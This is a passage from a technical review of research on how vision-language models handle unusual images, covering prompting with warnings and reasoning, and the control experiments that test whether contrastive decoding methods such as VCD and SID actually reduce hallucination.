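Lack of knowledge does not explain most of the misses. When the prompt stated the anomaly and asked why it was odd, the models gave an acceptable explanation in about 85% of cases on average. GPT-4o explained 85% of the anomalies it had failed to report. These results suggest that teaching the models more about what is normal would help less than improving their ability to detect anomalies. They don't show that GPT-4o had detected the anomalies it left out, because a model can explain why a lift should have a button for every floor without using the image.

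### What models report when nothing is wrong

The lift picture illustrates the problem with false alarms. Five models reported something odd about the panel, but none mentioned the missing button. Three, including GPT-4o, flagged the star beside the button for floor 1, which is a common way to mark the ground floor. o1 reported that the floor numbers were out of order and that two braille labels looked identical.

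People sorted 86 of GPT-4o's false alarms by cause. In 44%, the model had misperceived the picture, as when it reported a missing chair although every place had one. In 49%, it had perceived the picture correctly but treated something normal as strange, like the star in the lift. The remaining 7% involved both errors. Some of the false alarms may also be real oddities that the annotators overlooked, since the descriptions were scored as if the annotators' list were complete.

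These scores combine the 52 normal photographs with the rest, so they don't show how often a model invents an oddity in an ordinary scene. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this with medical images in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*. They matched 100 scans and photographs of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers or two kidneys fused into one, with 100 images of typical anatomy. They asked ten models, "Can you see anything atypical in the attached medical image?" Most of the models answered "yes" for most of the typical images as well.

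Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 atypical images. When it explained what was atypical, it named the relevant abnormality in only 34.1% of those 99, though this was the highest rate of any model. A study that used only atypical images and accepted any "yes" would have scored it at 99%. Some of the images, including typical ones, may contain other findings that a doctor would consider abnormal, so some unexpected "yes" answers may be correct.

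The form of the question probably matters here. A model asked a yes-or-no question can answer "yes" without saying what is unusual. The prompt in *CAVE* instead asked for a description of the anomaly and allowed the model to report none, which all five models did in the published example of the man on the plank. For image descriptions, it seems sensible to ask what the unusual thing is and where it is, and to allow the answer that there isn't one.

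### Reasoning before the answer

*CAVE* also tested whether more elaborate prompts work better than the plain request. In the simplest, the model reasons step by step. In the multi-step version, it plans its reasoning, lists the main things in the picture and then looks for anomalies. A third method generates three step-by-step answers and keeps only the anomalies that appear in at least two.

The method in the last column of the table changes the picture but keeps the prompt's wording the same. A separate detection program draws numbered boxes around the objects it finds. All values are F1 scores.

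| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Multi-step | Two-of-three vote | Object marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 24.9 | 36.1 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 28.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 27.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 36.1 | 43.2 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 33.7 | 36.7 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 35.7 | 32.9 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 36.7 | 39.1 | 35.8 | 39.9 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 49.5 | 34.7 |
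| o1 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 52.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 54.3 | 56.6 | 53.7 | 40.7 |
| Average | 37.4 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 43.1 | 37.4 |

The vote gave the largest average gain, 5.75 points. The paper's text gives 4.83, but the individual models' scores support the higher figure. The highest single score was GPT-4o's 56.64 with the multi-step prompt, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have scored higher. The table implies that the multi-step prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 8 points, but a separate analysis in the same paper gives a gain of 16.4, which would bring it to almost 60.

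Most of the benefit of voting came from fewer false alarms. Average precision rose from 41.2% to 51.7%, while recall rose only from 35.4% to 37.5%. However, the recall figures are questionable. Hits and misses should add up to the same number of anomalies under every prompt, but they add up to about 339 for the plain request and 386 for the vote. Dividing both sets of hits by the 334 anomalies on the list gives a rise in recall from about 36% to 43%, so voting may find more anomalies than the published recall figures indicate. It also takes more computation, because the model has to write three answers and then merge them.

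Among the GPT-4o false alarms that people examined, the multi-step reasoning prompt raised the share caused by misperception from 44% to 68% and lowered the share caused purely by reasoning mistakes from 49% to 32%. One would expect this if reasoning helps a model dismiss a harmless detail, such as a star in a lift, but does little to help it see whether a chair is there.

The object marks raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 15.9 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 10.5. Misplaced boxes seem to have been part of the problem. With the marks in place, GPT-4o described an oddly eaten avocado as a banana shaped like a telephone receiver, and said a badly parked car was standing on the roof of a house.

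Longer reasoning has been tested mainly on counting. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built VLMBias, a test using 1,392 images of familiar things with a small change, such as an animal with an extra leg, an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a chessboard with a missing piece. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the wrong answer the researchers expected.

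Even the 17.05% figure is somewhat inflated, because it includes yes/no questions about optical illusions. The models scored 51% on those questions, where guessing would give 50%. They averaged about 11% on the other six kinds of image.

Vo and colleagues then compared accuracy with the number of reasoning tokens that o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 used. As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so beyond that peak, longer reasoning came with fewer of the usual answers but more of other wrong ones. This comparison can't show that the extra reasoning caused the decline, because the models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. In 36.1% of cases, o3 did not reason at all.

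Mayer and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the amount of reasoning themselves. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at low, medium and high reasoning levels on questions about anatomy, such as how many fingers or kidneys an image shows. On atypical images, GPT-5 answered 42.9%, 43.9% and 43.0% of the questions correctly. The other two models also varied by no more than 4 points, with no consistent trend. On typical images, GPT-5's accuracy rose 6 points from the low to the high level.

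Turning reasoning on may help more than extending it. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested this on 554 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair shows something ordinary, like a car with four wheels, and the other shows it with a different number of parts, like a car with six. Reasoning raised accuracy on the altered images by an average of 3.8 points across four open models, two small and two large, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The result comes from a single run with random sampling, so the gain for any one model is uncertain.

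### Orders to ignore prior knowledge and to check again

If models answer from memory, a prompt can tell them not to. Vo and colleagues put "Do not assume from prior knowledge" before each question and told the model to rely only on what was visible. In a separate experiment, they asked the model to double-check its answer. The table shows accuracy on VLMBias in percent.

| Model | Question only | "Do not assume" | Double-check |
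|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| o3 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| o4-mini | 20.3 | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| Average | 17.05 | 18.92 | 19.75 |

The "do not assume" instruction added 1.87 points on average, and the double-check prompt added 2.70. When Vo and colleagues repeated the basic test five times with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the scores varied by well under one point, so the larger gains in the table are probably real. Gains of around 0.4 points, such as o3's with "do not assume", could easily be chance.

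The same repetitions suggest why a second look helps so little. The two models gave their most frequent answer about 93% of the time and, when asked, put their confidence at 91% on average, so a request to double-check will often produce the same answer again. Telling a model not to assume helps only if it can identify which of its answers are assumptions. A model that has recognised a chicken may produce "two legs" in the same way whether or not it has counted them.

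Similar instructions did no better with medical images. Telling the models to ignore "population biases" did not help. Mayer and colleagues tried nine more variants on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. One asked the model to reconsider its first answer, another restricted it to what was visible, and a third had it reason in German, in case the expectations were tied to English. With every variant, the models were still less accurate on atypical images than on typical ones.

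The variant most relevant to image captions told the model to describe the image in detail and then answer from that description alone. Mayer and colleagues scored only the answers, but if the descriptions had reliably mentioned a sixth finger, the models should have been able to give the correct number of fingers. The remaining gap in accuracy hints that the descriptions often left out the abnormality or got it wrong, though other explanations are possible, such as a model disregarding its own description.

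Models also rarely answered "Unsure" when the prompt allowed it, choosing it for 2.5% of the atypical images and 3.1% of the typical ones. A model that misreads an unusual element is therefore unlikely to indicate uncertainty in its description.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether naming the subject in the question triggers the model's prior. They replaced the name with a general term, so that "this parrot" became "this animal", and accuracy and bias hardly changed. The models evidently recognised the parrot from the picture, which careful wording can't prevent.

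### Warnings that the picture may be atypical

A warning adds the information that exceptions are likely. In the CounterCount experiment, the prompt included the sentence "Some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic," followed by an instruction to count only what was visible. Average accuracy on the altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8% across 16 models, and the share of answers that gave the usual, wrong count fell by 4.8 points from 39.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 91.6% without the warning and changed little with it. People scored 97.5% on the altered images without the warning and 97.8% with it.

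The gain of 4.3 points is small, but it is larger than guessing alone would probably produce. Each question had four possible answers, including the usual count and the correct one. If the models had merely dropped the usual count in some cases and guessed among the other three, about a third of those guesses would have been right, for a gain of roughly 1.6 points. The larger gain suggests that the models had some information about the right answer and that the warning helped them use it.

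The 16 models include GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026, so the weakness is not confined to old models. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered 96.9% of the questions about ordinary images and 47.5% of those about altered images without the warning. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model, reached 64.6% on the altered images. The 4.3-point gain is an average, so a particular model may gain more or less.

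In the medical test, the prompt included an instruction to keep in mind that the image "might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy". Seven of the eight models gained between 4 and 14 points on the atypical images, while the open model GLM-4.5V lost 6. With only 100 atypical images, the margin of error for a single model is around 6 points, so the smallest gains and GLM-4.5V's loss may be partly due to chance. The prompt also gave the model the role of a medical expert and an instruction to rely solely on the image, but the ineffective prompt about population biases did too. The benefit therefore probably came from the mention of rare cases.

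Vo and colleagues tried a much stronger statement. After two worked examples, they added, "HINT: This is an animal with an unusual number of legs," which was always true in this test. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.8% with the examples alone to 60.8%. o4-mini's bias rate, the share of answers giving the usual number, fell from 77.9% to 13.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 2.6% to 8.3%. With the hint, nearly 79% of its answers were some other wrong number.

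A fall in the bias rate is not enough to recommend a prompt, as the result for o4-mini shows. A description that gives a five-legged dog six legs tells the reader that the dog is unusual, but it is still false. GPT-4.1's gain is also hard to interpret, because the test with the hint included no normal animals. A model that responded to the hint by always giving one more than the usual number would have scored 100% without counting.

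Mayer and colleagues did include typical images when they tested an even stronger prompt. They told the model that the image was likely to show atypical anatomy, suggested a specific atypical answer, and instructed it to answer differently only if it had direct visual evidence. The suggested answer was correct for atypical images but wrong for typical ones, where it was taken from an atypical case of the same question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

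| Model | Atypical, neutral prompt | Atypical, with suggestion | Typical, neutral prompt | Typical, with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44 | 95 | 80 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 82 | 81 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 50 | 67 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 51 points on the atypical images and lost 38 on the typical ones. For the other two models, the gains and losses were almost equal. This prompt is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the answer beforehand, but the results show how easily wording can reverse a model's errors. GPT-5 often reported the usual anatomy where it was absent when given the neutral prompt, and often reported rare anatomy where there was none when given the suggestion.

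### How a warning can change the answer but not what the model sees

A simplified calculation helps to explain these results. Suppose a model has to decide whether a bird has two legs or three. Its preference for "three" depends on what it expected beforehand and on what the image features indicate. On a logarithmic scale the two add up:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{three})}{P(\text{two})} = \text{expectation} + \text{evidence}$$

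This is Bayes' rule for combining prior odds with new evidence. The model answers "three" if the sum is positive and "two" if it is negative. Real models don't follow the rule exactly, but the rule shows which part of the decision a warning is likely to affect. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the evidence is +2 for a picture of a three-legged bird and −2 for a picture of a normal one.

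| Instruction | Expectation | Three-legged bird | Two-legged bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | −4 | −2, answers "two" (wrong) | −6, answers "two" (right) |
| Mild warning | −1 | +1, answers "three" (right) | −3, answers "two" (right) |
| Strong presumption | +3 | +5, answers "three" (right) | +1, answers "three" (wrong) |

The warnings change only the expectation, and by the same amount for both pictures. The evidence still differs by 4 in every row, so the model is no better at telling the two birds apart. A mild warning corrects the error because the evidence for the third leg was already there but the expectation had outweighed it. The CounterCount results look like this case. A strong presumption changes the expectation too much and causes a false alarm on the normal bird, much as the suggested answers did with typical anatomy.

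If the model can't make out the third leg at all, the evidence is 0 for both pictures, so it gives the same answer to both, whatever the prompt. A strong warning will make it answer "three" every time, and it will then get a perfect score on a test that uses only three-legged birds.

Testing on paired normal images helps show whether a model is using the image. A model that ignores the image and always gives the usual answer scores 0% on the atypical images and about 100% on the typical ones. A model that always accepts the suggested rare answer gets the opposite result. In both cases the two accuracies add up to about 100, so only a higher total indicates that the model is using the image. With the neutral medical prompt, the totals were 124 for GPT-5, 121 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 108 for Llama 4 Maverick. When the prompt suggested the rare answer, they were 137, 125 and 107.

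The large gains on atypical images shrink to modest ones for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and disappear for Llama 4 Maverick. Even GPT-5's increase doesn't necessarily mean that it detected more, because the prompt had given the exact answer for the atypical images, and confirming an answer is easier than finding it.

An instruction could also improve the evidence, for example by making the model examine the legs one by one. The totals cannot prove this, since a mild warning can raise the total by changing only the model's expectation, as in the invented example. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants better descriptions, as long as the model still describes normal pictures correctly. It matters more when the unusual element is hard to see, because changing the expectation then only replaces one kind of error with another.

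Warnings can also enter a prompt unintentionally. Mayer and colleagues turned 70 of their images into questions about medical decisions, such as whether one team of doctors was enough for a delivery when the scan might show triplets. The cautious option was correct only for the atypical images. GPT-5 chose correctly for 88.6% of the atypical images but only 22.9% of the typical ones. It had mostly chosen the cautious option, so a test without typical images would have made it appear to recognise rare anatomy very well.

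### Applying the results to descriptions

To get a model to mention unusual things in a description, the prompt has to ask for them directly. This worked for GPT-4o in Shin's small test with a star pasted onto medical images. A warning about leg counts won't necessarily make a model mention legs in its description.

Missing things will probably need separate attention, since they had the lowest scores in *CAVE* with the plain request. Alzahrani and colleagues found a similar weakness in their counting test, where models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the images with parts removed but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A general request to mention anything unusual may therefore lead a model to report a fifth leg on one dog but overlook a missing leg on another. A prompt could also ask whether anything expected is absent, but this may produce more false reports of missing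 objects.

The strength of the warning should depend on the pictures the model will receive. A mild statement that some pictures contain unusual details did little harm in the CounterCount test, where half of the images were altered. Most people's photographs contain far fewer oddities, so even a small rise in false alarms could outweigh the gain. A prompt that presumes every picture is odd suits only a collection already selected for its oddities.

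Developers should also test the wording on the model they plan to use, with both normal and unusual pictures. The same warning helped seven models but apparently hurt GLM-4.5V, and the two-of-three vote improved every model in *CAVE* except Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

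## Contrastive decoding and its control experiments

Contrastive decoding changes how the program chooses each word, without changing the prompt. The model runs twice, once on the real input and once on a damaged copy, and the program penalizes words that score well even with the damaged copy. In theory, this should help the model mention unusual elements, because it can guess without the image that Einstein is holding a notebook, but not that he is holding a smartphone. Control experiments have since cast doubt on whether the best-known versions work for this reason.

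None of the studies in this section counted how often a plain description mentions an unusual element. The studies that used plain descriptions checked them for objects that were not in the photographs, which were ordinary ones, and those that used strange pictures scored answers to questions or to requests to explain what was unusual.

### The rule and a worked example

For each candidate word *w*, the program combines the two logits:

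$$z_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+a)\,z_{\text{real}}(w) - a\,z_{\text{damaged}}(w)$$

The number *a* sets the strength of the contrast, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose *a* = 1, the damaged input is a noisy copy of the picture, and the model has written "Einstein is holding a". The logits below are invented.

| Candidate | Real image | Noisy image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pipe | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2 × 5.0 − 4.8 = 5.2 |
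| smartphone | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2 × 4.6 − 2.0 = 7.2 |

With only these two candidates, the probability of "smartphone" rises from 40% to 88%. Noise barely changes the model's score for "pipe", which it associates with Einstein anyway, but greatly lowers its score for "smartphone".

The same rule in terms of probabilities shows what it rewards:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p_{\text{real}}(w) \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{real}}(w)}{p_{\text{damaged}}(w)}\right)^{a}$$

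The fraction is large for words that depend on the image. If the damaged input contains no image, the logarithm of the fraction is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the image, the same measure that Qu and Xie applied to pairs of words.

Methods differ mainly in how they damage the input. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds random noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image intact and puts a misleading instruction before the prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that the model's early layers rank as least important. M3ID removes the image and subtracts more as the text gets longer.

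Subtraction alone can promote nonsense. A word with a logit of −3 for the real image and −12 for the noisy one would score 6 and beat "pipe". Leng and colleagues therefore added a plausibility constraint, which discards every word whose probability under the real image is less than a set fraction β of the leading word's:

$$p_{\text{real}}(w) \ge \beta \times \max_v p_{\text{real}}(v)$$

They set β to 0.1, which can also remove the right word. Suppose "smartphone" has a logit of only 2.4, which falls to −1.0 under noise. Its new score is 2 × 2.4 + 1.0 = 5.8, which still beats "pipe" at 5.2. But its original probability is only e<sup>2.4 − 5.0</sup> = 0.074 times that of "pipe", so the constraint discards it. A threshold of 0.1 rules out any word whose original logit is more than 2.3 below the highest, however strongly the contrast supports it.

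The example also starts from a convenient point, since the text already reads "Einstein is holding a". Contrastive decoding reweights words at every step, so it could in principle make "holding" more likely earlier in the sentence. But it has no step that checks for anything the text has left out, so the description may still omit unusual elements.

### First results on strange pictures

Leng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise to the picture, the model's probability shifted from "black" toward "yellow" and "green". In this case, running the model on the noisy image does seem to expose its prior.

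They also had OpenAI's GPT-4V rate descriptions and other open-ended answers for 24 varied images on a ten-point scale. With VCD, accuracy ratings rose from 3.23 to 4.15 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 4.76 to 6.69 for Qwen-VL, and ratings for detail rose too. One example shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi. The ordinary description already mentioned the unusual element, the ironing, but wrongly had the man standing on a wine rack. The VCD description removed the wine rack and put the ironing on a table.

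The first direct test on a collection of strange pictures came from Chung and Yu (2023), in *VLIS*. Their method takes the probabilities of a text-only language model and multiplies them by the ratio that contrastive decoding uses:

$$\text{score}(w) = p_{\text{text}}(w)^{1/\tau} \times \frac{p_{\text{VLM}}(w \mid \text{image})}{p_{\text{VLM}}(w \mid \text{blank})}$$

The parameter τ controls how much weight the text-only model gets. For the denominator, Chung and Yu average the VLM's probabilities for a black image and a white one. They also discard words that the text-only model gives a probability below 0.001. Generating each word therefore takes three runs of the VLM and one of the text-only model.

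The VLIS paper tested its method on the weird and normal pictures in WHOOPS!. The VLM generated an explanation of what was unusual about each picture, and GPT-3, given only these explanations, chose which picture was the weird one. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-3 chose correctly in 59% of cases with LLaVA's explanations and in 73% when LLaVA used VLIS, about the same as with captions written by people (74%). For another VLM, Lynx, VLIS raised the figure from 71% to 80%.

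These are sizeable gains, but the contrast may not be responsible for all of them. For the Einstein picture, LLaVA alone wrote that it was uncommon to see a scientific professional using a cell phone. With VLIS, it named Einstein and explained that he lived before smartphones. The text-only model, Vicuna, may have supplied much of that. In another sample, LLaVA described rubber ducks as ducklings, and VLIS corrected this prior-driven error. Chung and Yu tested a plain mixture of the two models, without the contrast, on general questions about images, and it did worse than VLIS. Their reported WHOOPS! results include no such control. Because the prompt asked what was unusual, the test also can't show whether VLIS would mention the smartphone unasked.

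### Controls that reproduce the gains

Most of the evidence for VCD came from POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. For half of the questions, the object is present. The absent objects are arbitrary in the "random" setting, while in the "adversarial" setting they are things that often appear alongside what the picture shows, such as a fork near a plate.

VCD was designed to reduce hallucination, but in Leng and colleagues' adversarial setting on COCO photographs, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 80.9% while producing more hallucinated objects. Recall rose by more than 10 points, but precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%. Together, these figures imply that the model wrongly confirmed about 22% of the absent objects with VCD and 15% without it.

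Yin, Si and Wang (2025) examined this pattern in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They recorded how often LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" under greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring word. The table shows percentages for two of the POPE sets, one of COCO photographs and one from the GQA collection.

| Decoding | COCO random, accuracy | COCO random, "yes" | GQA adversarial, accuracy | GQA adversarial, "yes" |
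|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Greedy with SID | 87.9 | 42.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| VCD's noisy run alone | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |

The model answered "yes" too rarely on the first set and too often on the second. VCD raised the share of "yes" answers on both, so accuracy improved on the first and fell on the second. As the last row shows, the noisy picture mostly made the model answer "no", although it was meant to make the model hallucinate objects. Subtracting the noisy run therefore pushes the answer towards "yes", whatever is in the picture.

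Yin and colleagues then built sham methods. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and another changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Neither helps the model distinguish present objects from absent ones, yet they produced gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

Their second objection concerns the plausibility constraint. Many papers, including Leng and colleagues', compared their method with random sampling, which sometimes picks an unlikely word. In one example, LLaVA was asked about a cell phone that wasn't there and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would give the wrong answer about one time in eleven. But 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the constraint removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly, even without the contrast.

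The choice of baseline matters elsewhere too. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025), which proposes SID, reports that VCD and ICD clearly beat random sampling on POPE but did slightly worse than greedy decoding when the absent objects were easy to rule out. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that the contrast spoiled some right answers but corrected a larger number of wrong ones.

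In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues extended the controls from yes/no questions to captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They gave three models 500 COCO photographs with the instruction "Describe this image in detail" and used CHAIR to find captions that named an absent object. The table gives the percentage of such captions, so lower is better. The constraint was 0.1 wherever it applied.

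| How the program chose words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID and the constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. The constraint alone also beat VCD on all three, by 4 to 5 points, and beat SID on two. With 500 captions, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so no single difference is conclusive. But the consistency across models makes it unlikely that VCD helped.

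In another control, Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread. With the random numbers, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions named an absent object, against 57.2% with VCD itself. For SID, the figures were 51.5% and 51.8%. Random numbers can't make a caption more truthful. They were probably too small to change many words, so that the constraint had most of the effect. Still, if the contrast had carried useful information about false objects, replacing it should have made the captions worse.

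On POPE, VCD pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's false "yes" answers further towards "yes", and pushed its correct "yes" answers by nearly the same amount. Adding one fixed number to the "yes" score of every question raised accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%, which was higher than with VCD, ICD or SID. The problem seems to be that the damaged run still contains much of the correct information. A simple classifier could usually tell from the model's internal state whether the object was present, even when the picture was noisy. ICD hardly hides the object at all, because it doesn't change the picture.

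The same thing could happen to Einstein's smartphone. If the phone remains recognisable through the noise, its logit might fall only from 4.6 to 4.4. Its new score would be 4.8, still below the 5.2 for "pipe".

Bendre and colleagues combined VCD and SID only with random sampling, so their caption results do not show whether adding either method to greedy decoding would help or harm captions. CHAIR does not count omissions, so it also cannot show whether a contrastive method made captions more complete.

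### Whether the contrast favours the true object

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured the contrast itself rather than the final scores. Adding the same amount to every candidate's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The contrast therefore helps only if the true word gains more than its false rival. In the worked example, noise lowers the logit of "smartphone" by 2.6 points and that of "pipe" by 0.2, so with *a* = 1 the contrast shifts the comparison 2.4 points in favour of "smartphone".

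CONCOR computes this advantage on 2,000 COCO photographs. Each has a multiple-choice question about which object it shows, with one true option and four false ones in the main version. Chen and colleagues chose some of the false options because those objects often appear with what is in the picture. They read the logits at the first word of the answer, before any constraint applies, so neither the constraint nor a bias towards "yes" can affect the measurement. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including those for AvisC, which builds the damaged run by altering the image's internal representation.

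| Method | Average advantage for the true object | Questions where the contrast favoured it | Accuracy, *a* = 1 | Accuracy, *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD favoured the false objects more often than the true one, and increasing its strength made it worse. ICD and AvisC nearly always favoured the true object, so increasing their strength improved them. SID had a large average advantage but was less dependable. It corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 correct ones wrong, whereas AvisC corrected 255 and made 15 wrong.

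SID and AvisC raised accuracy on all four models in both question formats, while VCD did not raise it in any of these tests. ICD's results were inconsistent, and on the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, an older VLM, it cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8% on questions with one right answer.

The accuracy gains call for some caution because Chen and colleagues measured them with random sampling and included no greedy baseline in their main results. Suppose the true object has a logit of 3.0 and a false one 2.5, and damaging the input halves both. The contrast then produces scores of 4.5 and 3.75, which widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.75. Sampling will pick the true object more often, even though the contrast has added no information and greedy decoding would have picked the true object anyway. This sharpening could account for part of the gains, but it can't explain everything, since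 it would never make the results worse at a higher strength, as happened with SID.

The results of Chen and colleagues and of Bendre and colleagues differ less than their conclusions do. Both groups found that VCD gives the true object no advantage and that the constraint alone improves captions. Both also found that VCD and SID make models more likely to answer "yes".

Bendre and colleagues seem to disagree with CONCOR about SID. They conclude that the contrast carries no signal about hallucination, partly because it raised the scores of false objects more often than it lowered them. AvisC would also fail by that standard, since in the answers it corrected, it raised the strongest false option by 16.2 points. But it raised the true option by 17.4, so the relative gain is the better test. Bendre and colleagues' data allow a rough version of that test. In LLaVA's captions, SID raised the scores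 of real objects by 0.85 on average and those of false objects by 0.27, and real objects also gained more on the other two models. VCD did the opposite on all three. The comparison is rough because these real and false objects were not competing for the same place in a sentence, but the result for SID agrees with CONCOR.

SID therefore probably carries some information about what is in the picture, but it didn't produce better captions than greedy decoding or random numbers. A detailed caption involves a hundred or more decisions, compared with one for a multiple-choice question, and an early change affects everything after it.

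Chen and colleagues also tested this effect. They had a model continue captions from two kinds of opening, a neutral one and one with extra descriptive details but no extra objects. With continuations of equal length, the descriptive opening raised the share of continuations that mentioned an absent object from 20.00% to 31.67%. The proportion of mentioned objects that were absent barely changed, from 23.70% to 24.10%, so the model may just have mentioned more objects. All five contrastive methods they tried made captions more descriptive, which could increase the number of false statements even if the contrast made the correct word more likely each time the model chose one.

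A richer description might also be more likely to mention the smartphone, but neither study could detect this because both used ordinary photographs, as does POPE. They mainly test whether a model invents an object, such as a fork, that isn't there. An unusual element is present but unlikely under the prior, so the contrast ought to have more to correct.

### Results on counterfactual images

A model that gives the usual answer to a strange picture may still be able to give the right one. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models answer each question about counterfactual images eight times. The share of questions with at least one right answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher than with a single try. Some of this gain is luck, because eight guesses at a four-option question will often include the right one. But a model can also give the right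 answer some of the time while favoring the usual one. For a picture of a chair floating in mid-air, about 87.5% of the answers put the chair on the floor and 12.5% put it in the air.

Ling and colleagues also tested VCD on three sets of such images. It answered 62.0% of the questions correctly on VLind-Bench and 43.2% on CAIT, which shows reversed roles such as a rabbit dragging a tiger. Nearly all the wrong answers on CAIT were the usual ones, so choosing at random between the usual answer and the right one would have scored higher. On CDH-Bench, the source of the floating chair, VCD scored 37.3% on multiple-choice questions and 50.3% on the others. NoLan, a newer method that compares the model's scores with and without the image, came within 3 points of VCD on every set.

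These scores are poor, but they don't show that the methods failed to help. The results include no score for the same model without the methods, so the underlying model may have been just as weak.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) do include such baselines in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*. Their method, Self-Critical Inference (SCI), contrasts the real image with several damaged ones, such as a black image and a noisy one, and averages the scores from the damaged images. It also rewords the prompt and keeps each candidate's highest score across the wordings. The number in SCI<sub>3</sub>, SCI<sub>5</sub> or SCI<sub>7</sub> is the total number of runs.

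Tang and colleagues built a test, DRBench, from questions that are hard for a given model. Its bias subset contains those where the model gave the same wrong answer with the real image and the damaged ones. On this subset, LLaVA-NeXT scored 0% by itself, 14.7% with VCD, 18.2% with M3ID and 27.0% with SCI<sub>7</sub>.

Each model starts at 0% because its test questions are ones it had answered incorrectly, so a method that merely changed the answers could only improve the score. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, and SCI<sub>7</sub> scored 24.9% on those, when random guessing would score about 25%. A fairer test is to try each model on the questions the other had answered incorrectly. On those, SCI<sub>5</sub> raised Qwen2-VL from 60.3% to 62.8% and LLaVA-NeXT from 32.9% to 36.6%.

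*MAGIC* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applies the correction only when the model's top two answers have similar scores. Otherwise, it keeps the top answer. The correction replaces the original scores with the difference between the scores for the real image and those for a black one, using two wordings of the prompt. If the top two answers are still close, MAGIC may add a second contrast with a greyscale, blurred or partly covered version of the image.

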